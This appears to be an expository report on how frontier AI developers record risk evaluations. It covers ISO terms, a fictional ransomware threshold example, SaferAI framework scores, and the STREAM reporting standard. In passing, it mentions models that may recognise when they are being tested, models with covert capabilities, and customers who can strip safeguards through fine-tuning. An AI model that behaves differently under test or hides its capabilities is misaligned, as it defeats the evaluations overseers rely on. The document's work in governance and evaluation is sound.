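# Documenting frontier AI risk evaluation: evidence, comparison with thresholds, and uncertainty

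## What risk evaluation is and why it is recorded

Risk evaluation is the step in risk management where an organisation compares its findings about a risk with criteria it set beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, take this step when they judge whether a new model could help someone mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon and, if so, whether they can still release it. They usually publish their decision and many test results, but far less often explain how the results led to the decision.

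AI researchers use "evaluations", or "evals", to mean tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warn that readers can easily confuse these model evaluations with risk evaluation, and they place the tests in an earlier step, risk analysis. Suppose testers set a new model to work on 20 simulated company networks and it breaks into 8 of them. That is a model evaluation, but even a very good one does not establish whether 8 is too many. Somebody has to decide in advance how many would be too many. Risk evaluation is the step of comparing the 8 with that limit, judging how far to trust the result, and writing down a conclusion.

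### The sequence, with one example

The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, gives guidelines for organisations of any size or sector. A company can assess itself against them but cannot be certified. ISO confirmed the text in 2023, but a third edition is at the committee-draft stage, so details may change. A companion standard, ISO 31073, contains the definitions. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2020) reproduces ISO 31000 word for word, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) does the same for ISO 31073.

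ISO wrote these texts for every kind of organisation, and they are abstract, so an example helps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a simple one in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Criminal groups with moderate resources use an AI model to collect email addresses at small and medium-sized firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. They then attack the firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model with the 8 break-ins belongs to a fictional developer that is worried about this scenario.

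Risk evaluation starts with criteria, the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should decide, among other things, how it will measure consequences and likelihood and how it will treat several risks in combination. Some industries set numerical criteria. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert in their memo to about one in 114,000 aircraft operating years. Frontier AI developers mostly describe their criteria in words. The fictional developer sets a capability threshold, a described level of ability that requires stated safeguards once a model reaches it. A model reaches this threshold if it enables a moderately resourced group to run a ransomware campaign that the group could not otherwise run. Nobody can test for this directly, so the developer adds an indicator,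 a measurable result that stands in for the threshold, and sets it at break-ins on 10 or more of the 20 networks.

Next the developer identifies risks by finding and describing what could go wrong, including the sources, causes and possible consequences. In this example, it traces how the gang could use the model's skill with code and text to leave a firm unable to open its own files. In practice, frontier AI developers tend to start from a fixed list of severe risks, whereas the standards call for a procedure for finding risks that nobody has listed yet.

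The tests are part of risk analysis, which aims to understand the risk and determine its level. ISO 31073 defines that level as a combination of consequences and their likelihood. The developer considers the 8 out of 20 result here, along with whatever else it can learn: how often such gangs succeed today without AI, what users of its previous model tried to do, and whether its filters catch requests for malware. ISO 31000 recommends combining techniques for severe and highly uncertain events. Analysts should also document their assumptions, exclusions, differences of opinion and the limits of their methods, and pass all of this to the people who decide. In the example, the important limit is that the testers gave the model two days and only basic hacking tools.

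Only now does the developer evaluate the risk. Eight is below ten, and on a mechanical reading the model stays under the threshold. But the testers doubt that two days with basic tools brought out everything the model can do, and two more break-ins would turn the result around. ISO 31000 has five possible decisions at this point: do nothing further, consider ways to treat the risk, analyse it further, maintain the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. The developer opts for further analysis, allows the model a fortnight and better tools, and gets 14. It then makes its determination, the recorded conclusion that the model has crossed the threshold. (It could also have determined that the model had not crossed it, or that it could not rule this out.)

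Similarly, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own policy. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI says that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

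Risk treatment is anything an organisation does to modify a risk, including giving up the activity. AI developers call these measures mitigations or safeguards. The fictional developer blocks requests for malware and lets only security firms whose identity it has checked use the model's full hacking ability. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and the developer has to judge whether it is acceptable and do more if it is not. The developer therefore evaluates risk at least twice, once for the model without safeguards and once for the model with them, and a record of only one evaluation leaves out a decision.

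Evaluating a model's risk twice may not be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's protections by stage: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse at scale once outside users have access. Each new stage changes who can do what with the model, so an earlier conclusion about its risk may no longer hold.

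### The documents a reader will meet

Anyone who tries to follow a real model through these steps will find the material spread over several kinds of document.

A framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework belongs to the first step because it contains the thresholds, and it usually also sets out which safeguards a developer must have in place when a model crosses one. Developers change these policies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. In the same month, Anthropic listed updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes are consistent with ISO's guidance that organisations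 should keep their criteria under review. A conclusion therefore makes sense only alongside the version of the framework in force when it was reached.

A system card accompanies the release of a model. In it, the developer describes its tests, which are part of risk analysis, and its safeguards, which are risk treatment. The developer also normally states which thresholds it believes the model has crossed.

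In a risk report, the developer argues from evidence to an overall judgement, so the document runs from risk identification to risk evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long chapter on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic builds the argument from eight numbered claims, two of which are divided into sub-claims. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) and that its threat modelling, the work of imagining how harm could come about, is sufficient (claim 7). Anthropic then describes limitations, including the possibility that models recognise they are being tested more often than it believes, and gives an overall assessment of the risk.

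A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Many other industries use safety cases, and a few AI developers have begun writing them for particular risks. A safety case addresses the evaluation step directly, since its conclusion is that the risk is acceptable.

The record is something else again: the full internal documentation of one risk evaluation, whether or not anybody outside the company ever sees it.

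### What the record should contain

Under ISO 31000, an organisation should record the outcome of a risk evaluation, communicate it and validate it at the appropriate levels. Read by itself, this recommendation would let a developer comply with a single line, such as "Threshold not crossed, approved by the safety committee."

In the Oxford memo, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards, and drew up recommendations for future standards on frontier AI. For risk evaluation, they want developers to state what information they consider, how they compare it with their criteria, and how they handle uncertainty or insufficient evidence. They found that the five frameworks rarely give this much detail, but acknowledged that developers may record it internally.

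The ransomware example shows why the recommendation has several parts. The information is the scores of 8 and 14 and everything else the developer looked at, including any evidence that pointed the other way. The comparison explains why the threshold was ten and why ten break-ins on simulated networks should be evidence about real gangs. The handling of uncertainty is the note about two days and basic tools, together with the decision to test again. Without that note, the first-round file would show a score of 8, a threshold of 10 and a model cleared for release, and would appear to be entirely in order.

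### What a record is for

The most basic use of a risk evaluation record is to let others reconstruct the reasoning. Someone who was not involved, such as a board member, an auditor or the signatory's successor, should be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, or find where it fails. In a risk management audit, as ISO defines it, an independent party obtains evidence and judges it objectively. If the developer kept only its conclusion, the auditor has very little evidence to judge.

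Writing down the argument behind a risk evaluation also lets outsiders criticize it. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, questioned the methodology of a risk report but still affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can assess the argument separately from the conclusion only if the argument is written down. If a company states only that a risk is low, outsiders can do little more than decide whether to believe it.

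Comparing developers is harder because they use thresholds differently, as Ziosi and colleagues describe in their 2026 review. Meta stops development or withholds the model when a threshold is crossed, while Anthropic and OpenAI attach a set of safeguards to each level. Two companies can therefore both announce that a model has crossed a cyber threshold and mean different things. Aviation avoids this problem because a regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone. As long as AI developers each set their own criteria, readers need records of the developers' reasoning to compare them. Even good records may not be enough, because it remains unclear whether one company's "high" means the same severity and probability as another's, or even whether the levels within a single framework are consistent with one another.

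Records also help developers learn from error, and ISO 31000 lists better risk management among the aims of keeping them. Suppose the fictional developer releases its model with safeguards, and a year later a gang uses it to shut down forty firms. The developer may never have identified the route the gang took, the tests may have understated the model's ability, the threshold of ten may have been too lenient, or the filters may have failed. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and if the developer recorded only its verdict, it learns that it was wrong but not why. The worst disasters are hopefully too rare to teach much, so a revised judgement like OpenAI's on Astra is probably more useful. Anyone with the record of the earlier assessment can see which new evidence changed the conclusion.

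### Recording and publishing

A developer can record all of this without publishing it. It can learn from its errors without an outside reader, and reconstructing an evaluation requires only someone with access to the records. Comparing developers requires someone who can see records from more than one company, but that could be a regulator. Keeping records private most hinders challenges to a conclusion, because colleagues who share an employer and a launch date are less likely to object than outside critics.

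ISO treats recording and reporting as related activities with separate considerations. Organisations should weigh the sensitivity of information when they decide how to create, keep and handle documents. ISO 31073 defines risk reporting as communication meant to inform particular internal or external parties. This allows for a full version of a report for the board, another for an outside reviewer and a shorter one for the public. Anthropic's August report has a section on the scope of its redactions.

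Developers have good reason to withhold some of the record. In the ransomware example, the full record would include logs of 14 successful break-ins. These logs are close to instructions, so publishing them would add to the risk the developer had just assessed. But a gang would gain almost nothing from the score of 14, the threshold of 10 or the reason for the second test, and these are most of what an outsider needs to follow the decision.

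If a system card gives no account of how the evidence compares with the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer withheld that account or never wrote one. A developer that withheld its record can release it later or show it to a regulator in confidence. If nobody wrote the reasons down at the time, the developer can offer only the recollections of people who by then know how things turned out.

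## What developers disclose about the comparison today

A reader can usually learn from a developer's published framework who will judge a new model, but it is much harder to find out how they will judge it. Several of the five developers whose frameworks Ziosi and colleagues examined require senior staff to review risk evaluations, but the developers rarely state what information those staff consider or how they compare it with the thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide with the chief executive whether certain measures were sufficient, and then share plans with the board. This makes the review process clear, but not what would lead the two of them to refuse.

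Developers also explain little about the steps before the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found little explicit justification for the thresholds. Anthropic went further than most by explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Developers that use several methods, such as tests and threat modelling, tend not to explain how they combine the results. Suppose the ransomware model breaks into 14 of the 20 networks, but three outside specialists think it is too erratic for a real gang to use. A typical framework includes no rule for weighing their opinion against the test result.

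Some developers do better on particular points. Microsoft compares its evaluations from before and after mitigation when it decides whether to deploy a model, and Anthropic allowed for further assessment if it could not show that a model fell below a threshold.

Some evidence supports the memo's concession that developers may record more internally. In an October 2024 notice on the page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability. Testers had not always let the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts. Anthropic added that its internal Capability Report disclosed these limitations. So at least one developer had an internal record of caveats that affect how far to trust a score, though this doesn't show that the record was good.

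### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured the gap by scoring the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0% for it, a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps gets 50%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Each of the 780 scores has a written reason, and two other researchers checked the scores for consistency.

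Stelling and colleagues gave companies overall scores ranging from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. For risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four areas they assessed, the median is 17% and the best score is OpenAI's 28%. They also calculated that a company adopting the best published provision on each criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas.

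One group of criteria is titled "Continuous Monitoring and Comparing Results with Pre-determined Thresholds". Scores in this group range from 3% to 51%, with a median of 18.5%. The title is a little misleading. The criteria cover how thoroughly and how often a developer tests its models, whether it checks that safeguards still work, whether it shares results, and whether it looks for new risks after release. None requires the developer to explain how it gets from a test score to a determination, so a company could in principle earn full marks without doing so.

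Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions, which was the strongest part of their decision-making. Stelling and colleagues also looked for an argument that the thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the developer's tolerance, the most risk it is prepared to accept. Six companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, and the best, Google DeepMind, scored 50%. These scores match the Oxford finding that developers describe the decision procedure much better than the reasoning.

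The twelve companies' scores for transparency about test results range from 0% to 77%. Scores for a wider group of transparency criteria, which covers what companies publish about their risks and governance and what they share with peers and governments, range from 20% to 72%. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to release its test results by category and its reasoning for the deployment decision. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all twelve score 0% on that criterion.

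The following scores from Stelling and colleagues are for the five companies that they treat as leading in model capability.

| Developer | Risk analysis and evaluation | Monitoring and comparison with thresholds | Transparency of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 51% | 77% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 39% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 24% | 43% |
| Meta | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| xAI | 21% | 3% | 21% |
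| Median of all twelve | 17% | 18.5% | 32% |

These numbers measure what companies commit to in writing, so a careful company with a terse framework scores badly, while a careless one can score well by promising a lot. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scoring also gives credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a threshold set far too high would still count.

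Small differences in rank probably mean little. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counts other things, such as safety research. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the third-ranked company, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, as the study discloses.

The study is also not fully independent of the Oxford memo. Siméon Campos of SaferAI contributed to both, and two more of the memo's contributors worked at SaferAI, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate teams. Both also looked at frameworks, which set out a procedure, while the reasoning about a particular model would normally appear in its system card or a risk report. Stelling and colleagues excluded system cards because their level of detail varies even between models from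 the same company. The size of the gap is therefore fairly well established for frameworks, but much less so for documents about individual models.

### From thresholds to tests at five developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, found no clear mapping in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks from thresholds to specific tests or numerical limits. Both companies described most of their thresholds in words, with an exception at each for AI research. For instance, someone with the right data could check OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, which is a jump as large as the one from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But frameworks often use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for the help a model must not give a weapon-maker, and readers can't tell which test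 result would count as meaningful.

Numerical limits alone do not solve the problem, as xAI's framework of August 2025 shows. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Results are easy to compare with these limits, but the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI does not tie the limits to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. Nobody outside the company can tell why a rate below 1 in 20 is safe.

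Meta's framework of July 2025 started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and listed abilities that could make each one possible. For the network attack, the example is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. Testers then know what to look for, but it takes further judgement to decide whether success on set challenges means that a model could take over a live company's network, and that judgement would have to be justified in the record.

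Google DeepMind explained some of its reasoning about safeguards in its September 2025 framework. It recommends much stronger security for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because thieves could use such models to build more powerful ones. Stelling and colleagues gave DeepMind the highest score for connecting thresholds to risk because of links like this. However, DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and attached no criteria for accepting the risk.

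OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its published procedures. Its contents list gives "Systemic risk acceptance determination" a separate section, directly after the one on risk analysis. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May as explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

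### Anthropic's third policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic has changed its commitments as well as its thresholds. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment and stopped prescribing lists of controls for future capability levels.

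Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company still promises to delay under some conditions, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

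GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company will not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the policy change broke promises many people had relied on.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed a threshold triggered a required set of safeguards, so outsiders could check whether Anthropic had done what it said it would. Anthropic now decides whether a model's benefits justify its risks. With fewer fixed consequences to check, outsiders depend more on Anthropic's explanation, which the new policy calls for.

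The explanation belongs in the Risk Reports, which version 3 introduced and which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe its evidence and safeguards, analyse the remaining risk, and discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the relevant threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether, and why, it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether certain decisions to use models internally since the last report still seem reasonable.

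If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, its policy requires it to include an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The policy also commits it to disclosing when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

The policy's list of report contents covers some of what Ziosi and colleagues want developers to make explicit, namely the information considered and, in general terms, the comparison. It has no separate item for uncertainty or insufficient evidence. Anthropic can discuss both, and did describe limitations in its August report, but a report could satisfy the list without doing so in any set form.

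### One explained comparison and one bare outcome

Anthropic, for example, explains what would cross its threshold for automated research. A model would cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. AI progress would also cross it by becoming twice as fast as it was without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic defines this doubling in terms of effective computing scale. If scale grows ninefold in a normal year, it would have to grow ninefold twice, or 81-fold, in a doubled year.

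In July 2026 Anthropic considered a hypothetical case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. It decided that the model in this case would not have crossed the threshold, because there could be "a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate". Anthropic links a kind of evidence to a conclusion and gives its reason, so critics can challenge the reasoning. For instance, the slowing factors might end sooner than the help from AI does, and progress would then accelerate.

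On 10 February 2026, Anthropic posted a notice about Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold at that time was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and Anthropic wrote, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold." The notice contains no test result and no account of how any result compares with the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling the threshold out is getting harder and requires assessments "more subjective than we would like". It mentioned the model's system card and published a report on sabotage risk the same day, so readers had other places to look. But readers most need to see the reasoning when a determination rests on judgement, and the notice doesn't include it.

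### Why the reasoning is missing

Immature measurement is the explanation with the best evidence. In 2024 Anthropic admitted it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and it dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer. It revised the definition of its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Such admissions are easier to believe because companies have little to gain from them. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own scores. Developers can borrow governance practices from banking and nuclear power, and the best available provisions would score 75% on governance, but good methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet.

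Still, poor measurement is a better excuse for an uncertain conclusion than for an unexplained one, because a developer can report what it doesn't know. The fictional developer wrote that it did not know how much ability two days of testing had missed.

Developers put most thresholds into words, and no company in the SaferAI study scores above 25% for numerical ones. This explains the missing explanations less than it first appears to, because a threshold in words needs more explanation than a number does. A reader can at least see which side of a numerical limit a result falls on, whereas somebody has to interpret "meaningful uplift" before the result means anything. Numerical thresholds were also sometimes possible. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress, but the September 2025 version, as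 Stelling and colleagues point out, referred only to "historical rates".

A change like that could come from a wish for discretion, and the frameworks contain plenty of evidence that developers want it. OpenAI reserved all final decisions for its leadership, including decisions to accept residual risk. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments. Anthropic found fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid" and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. thezvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy.

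A company that wants discretion over future decisions can still explain each decision fully once it is made, and Anthropic's Risk Reports depend on this being possible. The desire for discretion is a good explanation for vague frameworks, but it explains silence about a finished evaluation only if the company also wants to avoid being held to its earlier reasoning. The frameworks are no evidence of that.

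Secrecy accounts for part of the gap. Meta withheld the details of how each threat scenario could unfold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations, including the AI Safety Institute. Both had an obvious reason, but a developer can leave out the instructions for an attack and still explain its comparison, as with the break-in logs in the ransomware example. Where the sensitive material is a trade secret, as it may be for automated AI research, outsiders find it harder to tell whether an omission is necessary or merely convenient. Anthropic now commits to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason for it, which should help.

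Competition has clearly affected what developers promise. Anthropic cites it as the reason for its rewrite, and Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against what competitors' models already make possible. There is less reason to think that competition stops developers from publishing their reasoning. A developer that compares its model with its rivals' has to explain more, because it must describe those models too.

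The case that legal exposure leads developers to explain less is mostly conjecture so far. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation, so a cautious lawyer might well advise writing less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, which would give developers a motive to write less, but they give no example of a developer that removed an explanation for that reason. The timing does not fit very well either, since Anthropic and OpenAI published the frameworks in the study in the spring of 2025, before the Californian law passed. Both companies have since written more. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its governance framework five months later.

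## Recording the evidence that goes in

The fictional developer's model achieved only 8 break-ins in the first round because testing was limited to two days and basic tools. Many other conditions can change a result just as much, so the record has to describe them for every test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists these conditions in detail for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds a few more, such as the date of access and the version of the scoring rubric. The table below draws on both.

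| What to record | Likely error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and how it differs from the one released | Readers credit the released model with the results of a weaker draft |
| Active safeguards, and any attempts to get round them | A refusal looks like an inability |
| Elicitation: prompts, reasoning settings, extra training, staff hours | A weak effort by the testers looks like a weak model |
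| Tools, time and computing budget | The score describes a poorer attacker than the one in the threat scenario |
| Number of attempts, and whether the score is a mean, a maximum or the best of several | Readers compare scores that measure different things |
| Test format, number of tasks, changes to the published version, and grading | An easier test or a lenient grader looks like a more capable model |
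| Baseline: who took part, and under what conditions | Nobody can tell whether the score is high |
| Dates of the test and of the decision | Nobody can tell how old the result is, or whether anyone had time to think about it |
| Known faults, such as wrong answer keys or leaked questions | Errors in the test look like facts about the model |

Testers may work on a snapshot of a model that is still in training, which is often less capable than the version people end up using. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for an estimate of the difference in capability. There is no settled method for this, but a developer can run both versions on a test that isn't easy for either.

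Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. In an invented example from STREAM, a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the testers keep the best of five answers. The human experts in STREAM's examples average 62%, so the same model scores far below or slightly above them, depending on which set-up the developer reports.

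Small shortfalls in elicitation also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine aspects of a test each bring out 95% of a model's ability, and the losses multiply, the test brings out 63%. At 90% each, it brings out 39%. They point out that in practice, strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another. Still, a note that elicitation was "mostly good" could hide a large gap that readers could look for if they had a list of the settings.

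The number of attempts changes what a score means. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, if the attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts beforehand and stating the stopping rule and any dependence between attempts. The right number depends on the threat. A ransomware gang can see whether a break-in has worked, so its best result in 20 tries is a fair measure of the danger. A novice with 20 laboratory protocols may not be able to tell which one is correct, so the best of the 20 could overstate the danger.

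Grading can also introduce errors. If the answer key is too rigid, a correct answer can be marked wrong because the model used different units. Automated graders tend to favour models from their own family, so a developer that uses its old model to grade its new one should at least record that.

Public reports very often omit these details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 100,000 published results for basic settings such as the prompt template and the limit on output length, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside party had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developer 0.0%. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. The audit covers all kinds of benchmarks, not just those for dangerous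 capabilities, and developers may well have recorded the settings internally.

Academic studies also often omit test dates. Only 18.4% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited stated when the tests took place, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. If a developer cites a study that omits these details, its own evidence lacks them too.

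### The STREAM standard

STREAM began as a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti of GovAI, had written for analysing reports of weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and revised the merged version after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also used a nearly final version to grade two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording based on their feedback.

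The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a fuller level, worth one point. The table gives one criterion from each group.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of the minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a capability | Which scores would be, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
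| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model faced | For a shortened test, the original number and how the developer chose the subset |
| Elicitation | 3 | Methods, tools and scaffolding | Detailed description, with resource limits and sampling settings |
| Performance | 3 | A measure of statistical uncertainty | The number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How many people took part, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
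| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion on risk and how it affected the developer's actions | How much each test contributed, and what other evidence mattered |

At most 23 of the criteria normally apply to one test, because some are for human graders, others are for automated ones, and some apply only if there is a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They let a developer omit hazardous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

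Information counts only if it is in the report. If a test's creators published human scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This is a sensible rule for internal records too, since someone who opens the file three years later should not have to search elsewhere for the scores needed to make a comparison.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by perfectly describing a useless test. It applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It has only preliminary guidance for uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but no extension or second version seems to have appeared. Most of the criteria would suit the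 ransomware test unchanged. They already include a description of the software environment and of what counts as success when a model carries out a long task by itself.

### STREAM applied to three model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers graded separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

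For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4's report and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The reports had different strengths, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully, but no report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

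The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps are not violations. All three graders had helped write the standard, and other graders might have given higher scores. But Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the scores probably overstate how well the industry was reporting in early 2025. The models have long been superseded, and the scores are poor evidence about reports from late 2026.

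The individual cases have aged better than the scores. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting in virology, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and there o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, but a reader also needed to know that the easier version might not be able to tell the two models apart. (The creators published their recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have cited it.)

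Anthropic's report covered 33 private questions on bioweapons knowledge but printed none of them. A high score could mean that the model recalls facts or that it can plan an attack, and readers would need an example question, redacted if necessary, to help them tell which.

### Above average for whom?

McCaslin and colleagues warn that some model reports describe a score as "above human average" without defining the humans. Suppose the ransomware model's 8 break-ins are above the human average. That would be alarming if the humans were professional security testers, but would mean very little if they were office workers who broke into nothing.

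A record should therefore give the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It should also cover how much time they had, what tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try hard. Bored or rushed participants produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology benchmark scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with human scores. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

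This repair was still imperfect, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, which favoured the model. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch, and a developer that borrows a baseline from another study should do the same. If no human baseline is possible, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to explain why and offer another point of reference, such as score ranges that an expert panel considers dangerous.

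### Safeguards on or off

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found the second common defect in reports on models from 2024. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 came only from versions with safeguards. Google wrote that the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no rates. According to Bowen and colleagues, customers could easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on data of their choice. Meta published a single sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, and readers could not tell whether it applied with or without safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without defining how low. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing results both with and without safeguards.

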